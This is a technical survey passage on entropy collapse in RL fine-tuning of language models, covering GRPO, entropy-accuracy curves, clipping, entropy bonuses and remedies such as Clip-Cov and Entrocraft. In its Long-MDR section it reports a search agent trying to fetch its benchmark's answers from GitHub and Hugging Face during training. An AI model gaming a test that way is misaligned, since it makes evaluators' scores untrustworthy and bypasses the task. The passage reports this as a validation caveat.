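The game and robot agents in the previous tests mostly began with little preference for particular actions. A language model begins reinforcement learning with strong preferences, because pretraining has already taught it which words are likely to follow a given text. In the exact-gradient results, plateaus on one-state tasks appeared only when the starting policy was uneven, so we might expect them in language models.

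### Tokens as actions, answers in groups

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) describe this in reinforcement learning terms in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, which is then added to the text.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, entropy can be as high as ln 150,000, or 11.9 nats, at each step. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the mathematics model started training at about 0.25 nats per token, which is about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07.

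Entropy varies a lot between tokens around that average. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports higher entropy at tokens that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however". Even at an average of 0.25 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a total entropy of about 125 nats, so the model can still write an enormous number of different answers, even if many differ only in wording.

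Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or code with tests. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it arrives only when the answer is complete. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight, and gives each one the advantage

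A = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation).

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the update uses PPO's clipping. Gu, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* that with right-or-wrong rewards, an answer's advantage depends only on whether it is right and on the share p of right answers in its group. The advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. In a group of eight with one right answer, that answer gets 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If seven are right, they get 0.38 each and the wrong one gets −2.65.

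### How early the entropy goes

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew the most attention to entropy collapse with their study *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 pretrained models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems and tested them on eight benchmarks. They used GRPO and several other algorithms, with no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

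In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while test accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The first 800 steps accounted for 94% and 93% respectively, so the remaining 1,600 added only 7% of the accuracy gain.

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve fits the relationship between accuracy R and entropy H:

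R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Suppose a = 0.4 and b = 0.9. Accuracy is then 0.24 at 0.5 nats, 0.46 at 0.1 nats and 0.50 at zero. Since entropy can't go below zero, accuracy can't exceed b − a, and a model that has already fallen to 0.1 nats has only 0.04 left to gain.

Replacing GRPO with either of two other algorithms hardly changed the curve for a 7-billion-parameter model, so Cui and colleagues concluded that the constants a and b reflect the model and its training data. Within one model family, both constants varied smoothly with model size. A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted final accuracy with an average error of 0.5 percentage points on maths and 1.9 on coding.

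That forecast is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the rise had probably happened before it began. Those 36 steps were 15% of the run, and the average model made 76% of its gain in the first 8%. Cui and colleagues don't claim the curve is universal, because studies with other models or with off-policy data had found different entropy patterns.

### Whether lost entropy causes the plateau

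A curve fitted to entropy and accuracy describes how they moved together in runs where neither was held fixed, so it doesn't show what accuracy would have been if entropy had stayed high.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives the same curve from a model in which training only moves probability from worse ways of solving problems to better ones. For example, suppose a language model has 100 strategies, with success rates of 100%, 99%, 98% and so on down to 1%, and chooses evenly among the best n. Its entropy H is ln n and its average success rate is 1.005 − 0.005n. Since n = exp(H), this is Cui and colleagues' formula with a = 0.005 and b = 1.005.

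In the example, accuracy levels off as entropy reaches zero because the model has found the best strategy, and keeping entropy high would only lower the score. The same curve can therefore describe a run in which low entropy does no harm. (In Liu's more general version, the gap to the best score is proportional to exp(H/κ), where κ depends on how many strategies are nearly as good as the best one.)

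Experiments that change entropy directly are more informative, and their results are mixed. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with random rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right. They found that clipping lowered entropy in this setting, but lower entropy alone was not enough to improve accuracy. This counts against a literal reading of Cui and colleagues' claim that a model "trades" entropy for performance, but it leaves open whether low entropy blocks later gains.

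Gu and colleagues made the penalty for a wrong answer depend on how many other answers in the group were right. Entropy was lower than in the comparison run throughout training, but accuracy was higher. The guide *What Broke & Why* also records runs in which low entropy was "productive sharpening" and advises reading entropy alongside validation scores.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes runs in which different clipping limits drove entropy either close to zero or steadily upwards. Maths accuracy was worse at both extremes than when entropy stayed in a stable range. But changing the limits also changes which tokens the model learns from, so entropy may not be the only reason for the difference in accuracy. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) reports that runs with a controlled entropy curve kept improving.

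Petrenko and colleagues found that accuracy depended more on entropy throughout training than on entropy at the end. Runs with similar entropy until the last few steps scored about the same. This fits the idea that entropy matters while the model is still looking for solutions.

They also tested whether a collapsed model could still learn a new task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model either on competition maths or on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to complete tasks, and then continued training the best checkpoint on the other task. Models trained with GRPO, which removed nearly 90% of their entropy, did much worse on the second task than models whose training had preserved entropy. The result was the same in both orders, averaged over three seeds. The algorithms differ in other ways too, but this is some of the better evidence that entropy collapse harms later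 learning, even if the harm goes unnoticed on the original task.

Low entropy probably contributes to some plateaus, but the fitted curve adds little evidence for this. Cui and colleagues' own remedies beat plain GRPO with the same models and training problems, so the curve's ceiling isn't a fixed limit of the model and data.

### Why updates usually lower entropy

Cui and colleagues also worked out why entropy falls. Take a softmax policy in a single state. If the logit of action a rises slightly, entropy changes at the rate

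−π(a)(ln π(a) + H).

A step along the exact gradient raises that logit by ηπ(a)A(a). Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all actions gives the total change:

ΔH ≈ −η Σ π(a) · (ln π(a) + H) · π(a)A(a).

Since −H is the average of ln π, the bracket measures how far an action's log-probability is above or below average. The sum is therefore a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together:

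ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π, π·A).

*CE-GPPO* (2025) gives the same derivation in four steps. Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of actions that are already likely. *CGL* (2026) calls this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. One action earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing.

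| Probability of the rewarded action | Advantages of the three actions | π·A for the three actions | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | 0.21, −0.14, −0.07 | −0.099η |
| 0.2 | −0.2, 0.8, −0.2 | −0.14, 0.16, −0.02 | +0.066η |
| 0.1 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 | −0.07, −0.02, 0.09 | +0.032η |

For the top row, the three log-probabilities differ from their average by 0.445, −0.808 and −1.501. The covariance is 0.7 × 0.445 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.808 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 1.501 × 0.07, or 0.099.

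Rewarding an unlikely action therefore raises entropy, but a well-pretrained model's most likely answer is often right. Suppose the model's probabilities match its accuracy, so that across many prompts like this one, the most likely action is right 70% of the time, the next 20% and the least likely 10%. The average change in entropy is then −0.052η. Entropy would still fall slightly if these actions were right 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, respectively.

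Cui and colleagues checked the formula on a 7-billion-parameter model, treating each complete answer as one action. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely followed the fall in entropy. The covariance was larger for easy prompts than for hard ones, where the model's most probable answer is less reliable.

A few tokens had very large effects. At the first training step, a similar measure for individual tokens averaged 0.003 overall but 3.11 for the top 0.2% of tokens. Those tokens contribute about 0.006 to the overall average, twice its value, so the net contribution of the remaining tokens must be negative. The early fall in entropy is therefore the net result of larger opposing effects, which is why some remedies intervene on only a tiny share of tokens.

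### The effect of a single token

The covariance formula gives the average effect of an update, but real updates come from the tokens that the model happened to sample. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, derived the entropy change from one sampled token y with advantage A:

ΔH ≈ ηA[ −π(y)(ln π(y) + H) + Σ π(v)²(ln π(v) + H) ],

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

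With A = 1 and the same three probabilities, sampling the most likely token changes entropy by −0.141η, the next by +0.332η and the rarest by +0.321η. Multiplying each figure by the token's probability gives the entropy changes in the table above. Rewarding the rarest token changes entropy more than twice as much as rewarding the most likely one, but the model samples it only a seventh as often. A negative advantage reverses the signs, so penalising a likely token raises entropy and penalising a rare one lowers it.

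The part of the formula that depends on the sampled token changes sign at π(y) = exp(−H), which is 0.45 here. The remaining part is never negative, so rewarding a token with probability somewhat above that threshold can still raise entropy. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a different threshold, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities, or 0.54 in this example. To first order, rewarding a token with probability below this second threshold never lowers entropy.

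Zhang and colleagues then trained models on only one kind of update. With only the updates that raise entropy, entropy stayed high but the reward suffered. With only those that lower it, the reward improved early, but entropy then fell fast and exploration dropped. Much of the useful learning evidently comes from the updates that lower entropy, so blocking them all would be a poor way to prevent entropy collapse.

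Xu and colleagues used a similar token-level estimate to analyse GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Their estimate weights tokens by (1 − π)² instead of π, but gives the same signs in the three-action example. Entropy-lowering updates consistently outweighed entropy-raising ones. Entropy fell sharply within 50 steps and soon reached almost zero, whether the algorithm made eight updates per batch of answers or one.

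Petrenko and colleagues found a clearer difference. An algorithm that made one update per batch kept considerably more entropy than GRPO, which reused its answers for several updates. They argue that repeated updates make the fall in entropy larger, but that a single update per batch can still cause one if the model already suits the task well. That may explain the result from Xu and colleagues, who trained a specialised maths model on maths problems.

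### Clipping and rounding errors

The entropy formulas are approximations for small steps, and they ignore clipping. With random rewards, an answer's advantage has no connection with its probability, so the covariance is zero and entropy should stay constant. But Chen and colleagues found that entropy changes when the algorithm uses clipping. They attribute this change mainly to clipping and partly to the terms the approximation leaves out.

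Petrenko and colleagues traced another part of the problem to rounding. Training software often stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. PPO and GRPO compute their clipped probability ratios from these numbers, and rounding makes the ratios slightly too high on average. Good tokens then reach the upper clipping limit too early, and bad tokens reach the lower limit too late. Both effects tend to lower entropy.

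The researchers fixed the rounding and switched training to a more precise 16-bit format. They tested the changes with DAPO, a relative of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that rare tokens can gain more probability. Before the changes, entropy collapsed under DAPO on AppWorld; afterwards it rose rapidly. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that some earlier reports of entropy collapse may have been artefacts of numerical precision. For those runs, fixing the software may matter more than adding an entropy bonus.

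### Groups in which every answer scores the same

Training can also stall through advantage collapse (see the first section), in which all the answers in a group earn the same reward and so have zero advantage. *R3* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a critical limitation of GRPO. Advantage collapse doesn't require low entropy, since a model can give eight different wrong answers to a problem that is too hard.

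If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that a group of g answers is all right or all wrong is

p^g + (1 − p)^g.

In a group of eight answers to the same prompt, each correct with probability p, the chance that all are correct or all are wrong, which leaves no gradient, is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 92% at p = 0.01 or 0.99. Average accuracy can be misleading, because a model that always solves half the prompts and never solves the others has an accuracy of 50%, but none of its groups produces a gradient.

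Such groups are common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a GRPO run on a maths dataset with groups of eight, in which 58.8% of 16,882 training steps produced groups with identical rewards. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, the problem was worst on prompts where almost every answer succeeded. The model has little left to learn from such prompts, so harder prompts would help it more than higher entropy.

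Cui and colleagues filtered out prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong, but their models still levelled off. Zero-advantage groups therefore can't have directly cancelled the updates in those runs, although filtering may have left the models with fewer useful prompts.

A nearly deterministic model tends to give the same answer eight times, so low entropy and equal rewards can reinforce each other. Mixed rewards within a group don't fully solve the problem, because low entropy also limits the size of the policy gradient (*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, 2026), much as the factor p(1 − p) did in the two-action example.

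### Long supervised training before reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train the model to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). They then commonly choose the most accurate version as the starting point. Aphale and Liu (2026) found in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that this can be the wrong choice.

Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a model for writing code, on 5,000 programming problems and saved it at five points, after between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each version for the same 400 steps with a GRPO variant, using about 1,100 new problems and groups of eight answers per problem. They repeated everything with three random seeds and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, on 40 test problems.

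They also ran a similar experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. In the table, the best pass@10 comes from tests during training, with 20 answers per problem. The change in pass@10 comes from a separate evaluation before and after reinforcement learning, with 128 answers per problem. Absolute scores from the two aren't comparable.

| Model and passes through the data | Entropy before RL (nats) | pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL | Change in pass@10 from RL |
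|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | −0.067 |
| Qwen, 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | −0.017 |
| Qwen, 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | −0.061 |
| Qwen, 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | −0.110 |
| Qwen, 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | −0.148 |
| DeepSeek, 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 | +0.003 |
| DeepSeek, 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 | +0.021 |

For Qwen, the version with the highest pass@1 before reinforcement learning did worst during it, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the evaluation. The versions with the shortest and longest supervised training differed by 0.325 in their best scores during reinforcement learning. In the evaluation with 128 answers, those two versions had final scores of 0.597 and 0.553, a difference of 0.044. The best version in that evaluation was the one with 1.9 passes, at 0.643.

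Aphale and Liu's explanation combines both ways of stalling. Long supervised training lowers entropy, and the model then gives nearly identical answers, which earn equal rewards and so leave no gradient. With groups of eight, more than half the groups provide no gradient once the success rate drops below 0.083. In one run that started from the 5.8-pass version, pass@1 fell from 0.085 at step 50 to 0.020 at step 200. By the formula, 85% of groups would then provide no gradient, though this figure is calculated from test scores rather than counted from training groups.

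This explanation is incomplete, because a missing gradient can keep a bad policy where it is but doesn't explain why the policy got worse. At a success rate of 0.085, about half the groups should still have produced a gradient, yet accuracy then fell by another three quarters. Aphale and Liu suggest that weight decay and leftover optimiser momentum contributed, but they don't test this. Learning also didn't stop completely, since pass@10 in the same run recovered from 0.176 at step 200 to 0.331 at step 400.

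The role of entropy is also uncertain. Aphale and Liu measured it only for the first token of an answer, which may be a poor guide to entropy in the reasoning that follows. Across the 15 Qwen runs, higher starting entropy correlated with better results (rank correlation 0.69). But the version given 3.8 passes of supervised training had more entropy than those given 1.9 and 2.9 passes and still did worse. So the length of supervised training predicted the order of the results better than entropy did.

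They also tried label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over all tokens during supervised training, including tokens that can't lead to a right answer. In the one seed they tested, it reduced the best pass@10 of the 5.8-pass version from 0.527 to 0.214.

DeepSeek showed no such collapse. Its most heavily trained version had less entropy than Qwen's least trained one, but its pass@10 rose slightly during reinforcement learning while Qwen's fell. Its success rate was also more than four times the threshold of 0.083 from the start. This suggests the initial success rate may matter more than entropy, although two models that differ in size and family are not enough to separate the two effects.

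### Better first answers, fewer problems solved

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a model solves problem A with probability 0.4 and problem B with probability 0.1, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.005. Average pass@1 rises from 0.25 to 0.45. With 32 attempts, both models almost always solve A, but the original model solves B 97% of the time and the trained model only 15%, so average pass@32 falls from 0.98 to 0.57. The original model is already ahead with three attempts.

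*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this pattern for GRPO, and notes that entropy measures how concentrated a policy is but does not directly show whether repeated attempts will find a right answer. Petrenko and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that concentrates on solutions the model already favours and neglects others that are correct but less likely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe collapse to a worse match between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

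Liu proves that under certain conditions the loss is unavoidable. The proof assumes a fixed set of strategies, each of which solves a given prompt with a fixed probability. If every strategy is the only way to solve some prompts, then giving a strategy less probability lowers success on the prompts that need it, so any gain in pass@1 comes with lower success on some prompts. If the hardest prompts depend only on strategies with below-average success overall, success falls on those prompts, and the original model has the higher pass@k once k is large enough.

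If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt, the model can switch to it without lowering success on any prompt. If each prompt had its own policy, following the exact gradient would never lower success on any prompt. The loss therefore requires prompts to share a policy, just as ray interference required sharing between contexts in the two-context example.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the proof fixes the strategies and their success rates in advance, so it doesn't cover cases where training improves a strategy or produces a new one.

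A lower pass@k can also hold back later training. In the example above, a group of eight answers to problem B contains a correct one 57% of the time before training but only 4% of the time afterwards. In the other 96% of groups, every answer is wrong and every advantage is zero, so the model rarely has a chance to relearn how to solve the problem.

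## Entropy bonuses and their substitutes in language-model training (from 2025)

The simplest response to entropy collapse is to add the entropy bonus that A3C and PPO use. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, a paper by researchers at Purdue University, compares training with and without the bonus, using a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and 100,000 maths problems. The comparison was run with GRPO and with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of a whole answer instead of each token's. The table shows average results across three maths benchmarks, with 32 sampled answers per question.

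| Training method | Average accuracy | Questions solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.2% | 74.0% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 47.0% | 71.9% |
| GSPO | 47.4% | 72.0% |
| GSPO with an entropy bonus | 47.5% | 73.8% |

The bonus hardly changed accuracy. The differences in the right-hand column are larger, but each comes almost entirely from two questions, on tests of 30 and 40 questions. The researchers don't report the coefficient, so a better-tuned bonus might have done more. They also give no scores for the bonus in their longer runs, where GRPO's plateau was clearest. They cite a 2025 analysis by Han Shen, who found that an entropy bonus works well when there are few possible actions but has only a marginal effect on language models.

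### A bonus spread over 150,000 tokens

A standard entropy bonus pulls a policy towards probabilities proportional to exp(reward/β). With only a few actions, the bad ones end up with negligible probability. A language model chooses among so many tokens that the combined probability of the bad ones can be large even when each is very unlikely.

Suppose one token is right for a position and every other token lowers the expected reward by Δ. With only two tokens, the right one settles at a probability of at least 0.99995 for any entropy coefficient β up to 0.1Δ. With a vocabulary of 150,000, it settles at 0.99 for β = 0.06Δ, 0.64 for 0.08Δ and 0.13 for 0.1Δ, so raising β by two thirds turns a policy that is almost always right into one that is usually wrong. Even 0.99 is too low for long texts, since about 99% of 500-token answers would contain at least one wrong token.

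The effect of a stray token on reward also varies within an answer. A wrong digit can lose the whole reward, while an odd adverb may lose nothing. If a stray token lowers the chance of a right answer by 0.1, keeping strays down to one token in 10,000 requires a β below about 0.005. But a bonus that small does almost nothing to preserve sensible alternatives. If two reasonable approaches differ in success rate by 0.1, the worse one ends up with a probability of about two in a billion.

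A training run may never reach those resting points. A network can raise its entropy much sooner by flattening its whole distribution, because the same weights produce all the logits. Suppose the model gives the most likely token a probability of 0.93, one sensible alternative 0.069, and the remaining 150,000 meaningless tokens 0.001 between them. Shrinking every logit by 20% raises the alternative to 0.107 and the meaningless tokens to 0.039, making the alternative 1.5 times as likely and the meaningless tokens 39 times as likely. The meaningless tokens account for 83% of the gain in entropy, and therefore for most of the bonus from this change.

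Counting entropy as part of the return favours long answers, just as it favoured long episodes in games. Steeper discounting can limit this, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that language-model training commonly leaves future rewards undiscounted. At β = 0.01 and an entropy of 0.25 nats per token, 400 extra tokens would earn as much as a correct answer.

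### A search agent that collapsed, then overshot

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) records five attempts to control entropy in a 4-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. In the first version, which had no entropy control, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. The agent's attempts at each question became alike and earned similar rewards, so learning stalled.

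Versions two and three added an entropy bonus. With the larger coefficient, entropy exploded and the output became incoherent. The book gives inconsistent accounts of the smaller coefficient. In one summary, the pressure towards collapse returned, while in another, entropy exploded more slowly, after a temporary peak in accuracy. The bonus did not hold entropy steady in either account.

Verma concludes that no constant coefficient can work, because the bonus is a fixed force and the pressure towards collapse changes during training. The failure of two settings isn't enough to establish that. The bonus isn't really fixed either, since its pull relative to the reward grows as a policy becomes lopsided, which is why the two-action example had a balance point. The vocabulary calculation supports a weaker conclusion, that workable coefficients exist but lie in a narrow range that moves as the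 differences in reward change.

### Raising the upper clipping limit

For the fourth version, Verma dropped the bonus and used DAPO's higher upper clipping limit of 1.28, known as "Clip-Higher". A good token that starts at a probability of 0.01 and reaches the limit in every batch then needs 16 batches to get to 0.5, instead of 22 at the usual limit of 1.2.

This helps rare tokens become more likely, but it doesn't restrain tokens that are already likely. A token with probability 0.85 faced no effective limit even before the change, because 1.2 times 0.85 is more than 1. In Verma's run, entropy fell more slowly and then collapsed anyway. Verma warns that a delay like this can look like a cure in a short test.

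A uniformly higher limit even lets some fairly likely tokens gain probability faster. A token with probability 0.7 can reach 0.896 in one batch instead of 0.84. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, therefore made the limits depend on a token's probability, with a wider band for rare tokens than for likely ones. Loosening the upper limit for rare tokens made entropy rise steadily, because good rare tokens could gain more probability. Loosening their lower limit made entropy fall, because bad rare tokens could lose more.

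With both controls, Chen and colleagues could raise or lower entropy on a schedule. One schedule switches to the entropy-raising limits when entropy drops to 20% of its starting value, and switches back when entropy rises above a ceiling that falls during training. They report that their schedules reduced collapse and improved scores on several benchmarks. None of the schedules requires an entropy term in the objective.

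### Holding back a few tokens

Cui and colleagues found that a tiny share of tokens has a very large effect on entropy, and they based two remedies on that finding. Clip-Cov excludes some of the tokens with the highest covariance from the update. KL-Cov keeps them in but penalises the model for moving far from its earlier probabilities on them.

The fifth version of the search agent used Clip-Cov, with an entropy coefficient of zero. Clip-Cov excluded about two tokens in 10,000 from the gradient update. Entropy oscillated less and less, then drifted from 0.73 towards 0.64 by step 750. Since 0.64 is more than three times the first version's starting entropy, Clip-Cov didn't simply preserve the agent's original entropy.

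Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another. Each set had about 36 questions, so these gains amount to three questions and two. On tests with 500 questions per set, the fifth version was still the best of the five. However, its average score was 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference.

Clip-Cov may not be the only reason entropy stayed high in the fifth version. Verma lists that version with a new reward that credits good search behaviour only when the answer is right, and this may also have helped. In a separate run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated.

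A second agent, a 14-billion-parameter model that fixed software bugs, is a test of whether steady entropy leads to steady improvement. Its entropy first fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and its answers shrank to about four tokens. Clip-Cov, combined with a penalty for moving away from the original model, stopped both declines. After several more changes, the model stayed stable for 146 steps but learned nothing. Verma attributes the lack of learning to tasks that were too hard for a model of that size.

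In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) describe a run in which Clip-Cov failed. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because almost every answer was wrong, most groups gave no learning signal. The covariance rule also rarely acted, so it did little to help the model recover.

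### Steering the whole entropy curve

Another approach changes the weight given to right and wrong answers. Reinforcing right answers usually lowers entropy and penalising wrong ones usually raises it, so W-Reinforce gives right answers a smaller, fixed weight. EntroPIC adjusts the weights during training, much as soft actor-critic adjusts β. It gives wrong answers more weight when entropy is below a target and right answers more weight when entropy is above it.

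The Purdue researchers' method, Entrocraft, is blunter. The user sets a range for entropy. When entropy is below the range, Entrocraft discards every answer with a positive advantage before the update. If six of eight answers are right, for example, the update uses only the two wrong ones. When entropy is above the range, Entrocraft discards every answer with a negative advantage. Inside the range, training proceeds as usual.

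That example also shows that a constant target eventually fails, because wrong answers become scarce as the model improves and each entropy-raising update then depends on very few samples. With a fixed target of 0.5 nats, training became unstable after about 200,000 problems. It stayed stable when the target range fell gradually from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, and a straight-line decline worked slightly better than a curved one. Earlier researchers shrank β during training for a different reason, to let the policy settle on the best action.

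The table compares four methods in the longer runs.

| Method | MATH-500, 100,000 problems | MATH-500, 400,000 problems | AIME 2025, 100,000 problems | AIME 2025, 400,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2% | 76.6% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 76.0% | 78.8% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 76.5% | 77.5% | 10.9% | 15.0% |
| GRPO with Entrocraft | 76.9% | 79.9% | 13.1% | 16.2% |

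On AIME, a difficult competition, plain GRPO plateaued at 9% to 10% while all three alternatives kept improving. The plateau was premature, since the same model could go well beyond it on the same data. This is better evidence than a fitted curve of entropy against accuracy, because the researchers changed the training method and observed the effect on the plateau.

The evidence for precise entropy control is weaker. Entrocraft gained most of its lead on AIME in the first 100,000 problems. After that it improved by 3.1 points, while two methods that let entropy drift, Clip-Higher and Clip-Cov, improved by 4.0 and 4.1. Entrocraft improved the most on MATH-500 over the same period, but the scores have no error bars.

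Two comparisons from the shorter runs also complicate the explanation. Entrocraft averaged 53.5%, but EntroPIC, which also steers entropy to a target, averaged 46.6%, slightly below plain GRPO, so controlling entropy is evidently not enough to get Entrocraft's gain. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with Entrocraft also beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way, which averaged 51.9%. Luck or more careful tuning probably contributed to the smaller model's score.

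### Rescuing a run that has already collapsed

In *Long-MDR*, researchers let entropy collapse and then intervened. Their agent, a 9-billion-parameter model, answers questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Collecting one batch of attempts takes about 25 minutes on average once the agent is allowed 50 rounds or more, so they wanted as few training steps as possible to fall on a plateau.

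The detection rule from the first section tests for falling entropy together with a flat reward, comparing moving averages with set thresholds over several checks in a row. It uses the answer score as the reward and leaves out bonuses and penalties for behaviour, so changes in those can't hide a plateau.

The paper gives no values for these settings, which matters because the reported run has only 25 steps of 32 questions each. If success rates vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.35, the random choice of questions alone moves the average score by about 0.06 from step to step, so a plateau and a slow improvement would look alike over a few steps.

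After the rule triggered, they restored the model and optimiser states from the checkpoint at step 20. They raised the entropy coefficient to 0.005, cut the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015, and trained to step 25. Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run scored higher in validation than the original.

Three things changed at once, and no run separates them:

- **The learning rate.** For small steps, the change in entropy is proportional to the step size. A 25% cut would slow a fall by about a quarter but wouldn't turn it into a rise. It might still have helped accuracy by making each update less erratic.
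- **The bonus.** This is the most likely reason that entropy rose. The researchers don't give the earlier coefficient, so the size of the increase is unknown.
- **The rollback.** Returning to step 20 restored a policy that hadn't collapsed. In the two-action example, a bonus was much better at keeping a policy out of a corner than at getting it out, so the bonus might have achieved little without the rollback. Resuming also meant collecting new attempts, and those could have been better by luck.

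The higher validation score is uncertain too. The resumed run scored 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a web-search benchmark, with 75 rounds allowed, compared with 35.7% in the main evaluation, which allowed 50. Unless the original run was also validated with 75 rounds, its lower score could be partly due to the different round limit.

Leaked answers are also a risk. In a published training attempt from step 16, the agent searched GitHub and Hugging Face for BrowseComp-V³ and tried to retrieve the answer to its question. The researchers blocked such pages in the formal evaluation but don't mention blocking them during validation.

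A proper test would start from step 20 and train with neither change, with only the bonus, with only the lower learning rate, and with both, using three random seeds each. At 25 minutes a step, running each of the 12 runs for five steps would take only about 25 hours of data collection, plus the time for the updates. Another run with the stronger bonus from the beginning would test their claim that early training already explores enough and that more entropy would interfere with it. They report no such comparison.

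### Overall entropy as a guide

Experiments by Yu and colleagues give reason to doubt that high entropy is the right goal. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, using six methods and one random seed. The table shows four of the methods. Average accuracy is the mean across five maths benchmarks, with one answer per question. The other columns give the share of MATH-500 problems that a model can solve within 64 attempts.

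| Method | 3B, average accuracy | 3B, solved in 64 attempts | 7B, average accuracy | 7B, solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.1% | 92.8% | 19.5% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 24.4% | 93.0% | 31.7% | 93.0% |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8% | 93.2% | 28.6% (before it failed) | not reported |
| KL-Cov | 23.4% | 93.6% | 35.7% | 94.0% |
| GTPO | 24.0% | 85.6% | 31.4% | 89.6% |

GTPO, a GRPO variant, drove entropy close to zero early in training and still roughly matched GRPO's average accuracy. On the smaller model, Clip-Cov achieved the highest accuracy and finished with one of the lowest entropies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and did worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that higher overall entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for better results.

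The GTPO result supports the first half of that conclusion, at least for single answers. The rankings are less reliable, because Clip-Cov's 3.3-point lead over GRPO on the smaller model comes mostly from six competition questions, and with one seed, noise alone could change the order. The lack of a consistent relationship in this comparison is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The results with 64 attempts are also less favourable to low entropy. GTPO solved the fewest problems at both model sizes, far fewer than the untrained model. Its near-zero entropy may therefore have removed alternative solutions, a loss that a single answer doesn't reveal. Clip-Cov's result on the smaller model shows that low entropy doesn't always have this effect.

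None of the six methods is a plain entropy bonus, so the comparison doesn't test one directly, but it adds to the evidence that a model can improve without one. The best results in the Purdue experiments also came from a method with no entropy term in its objective.

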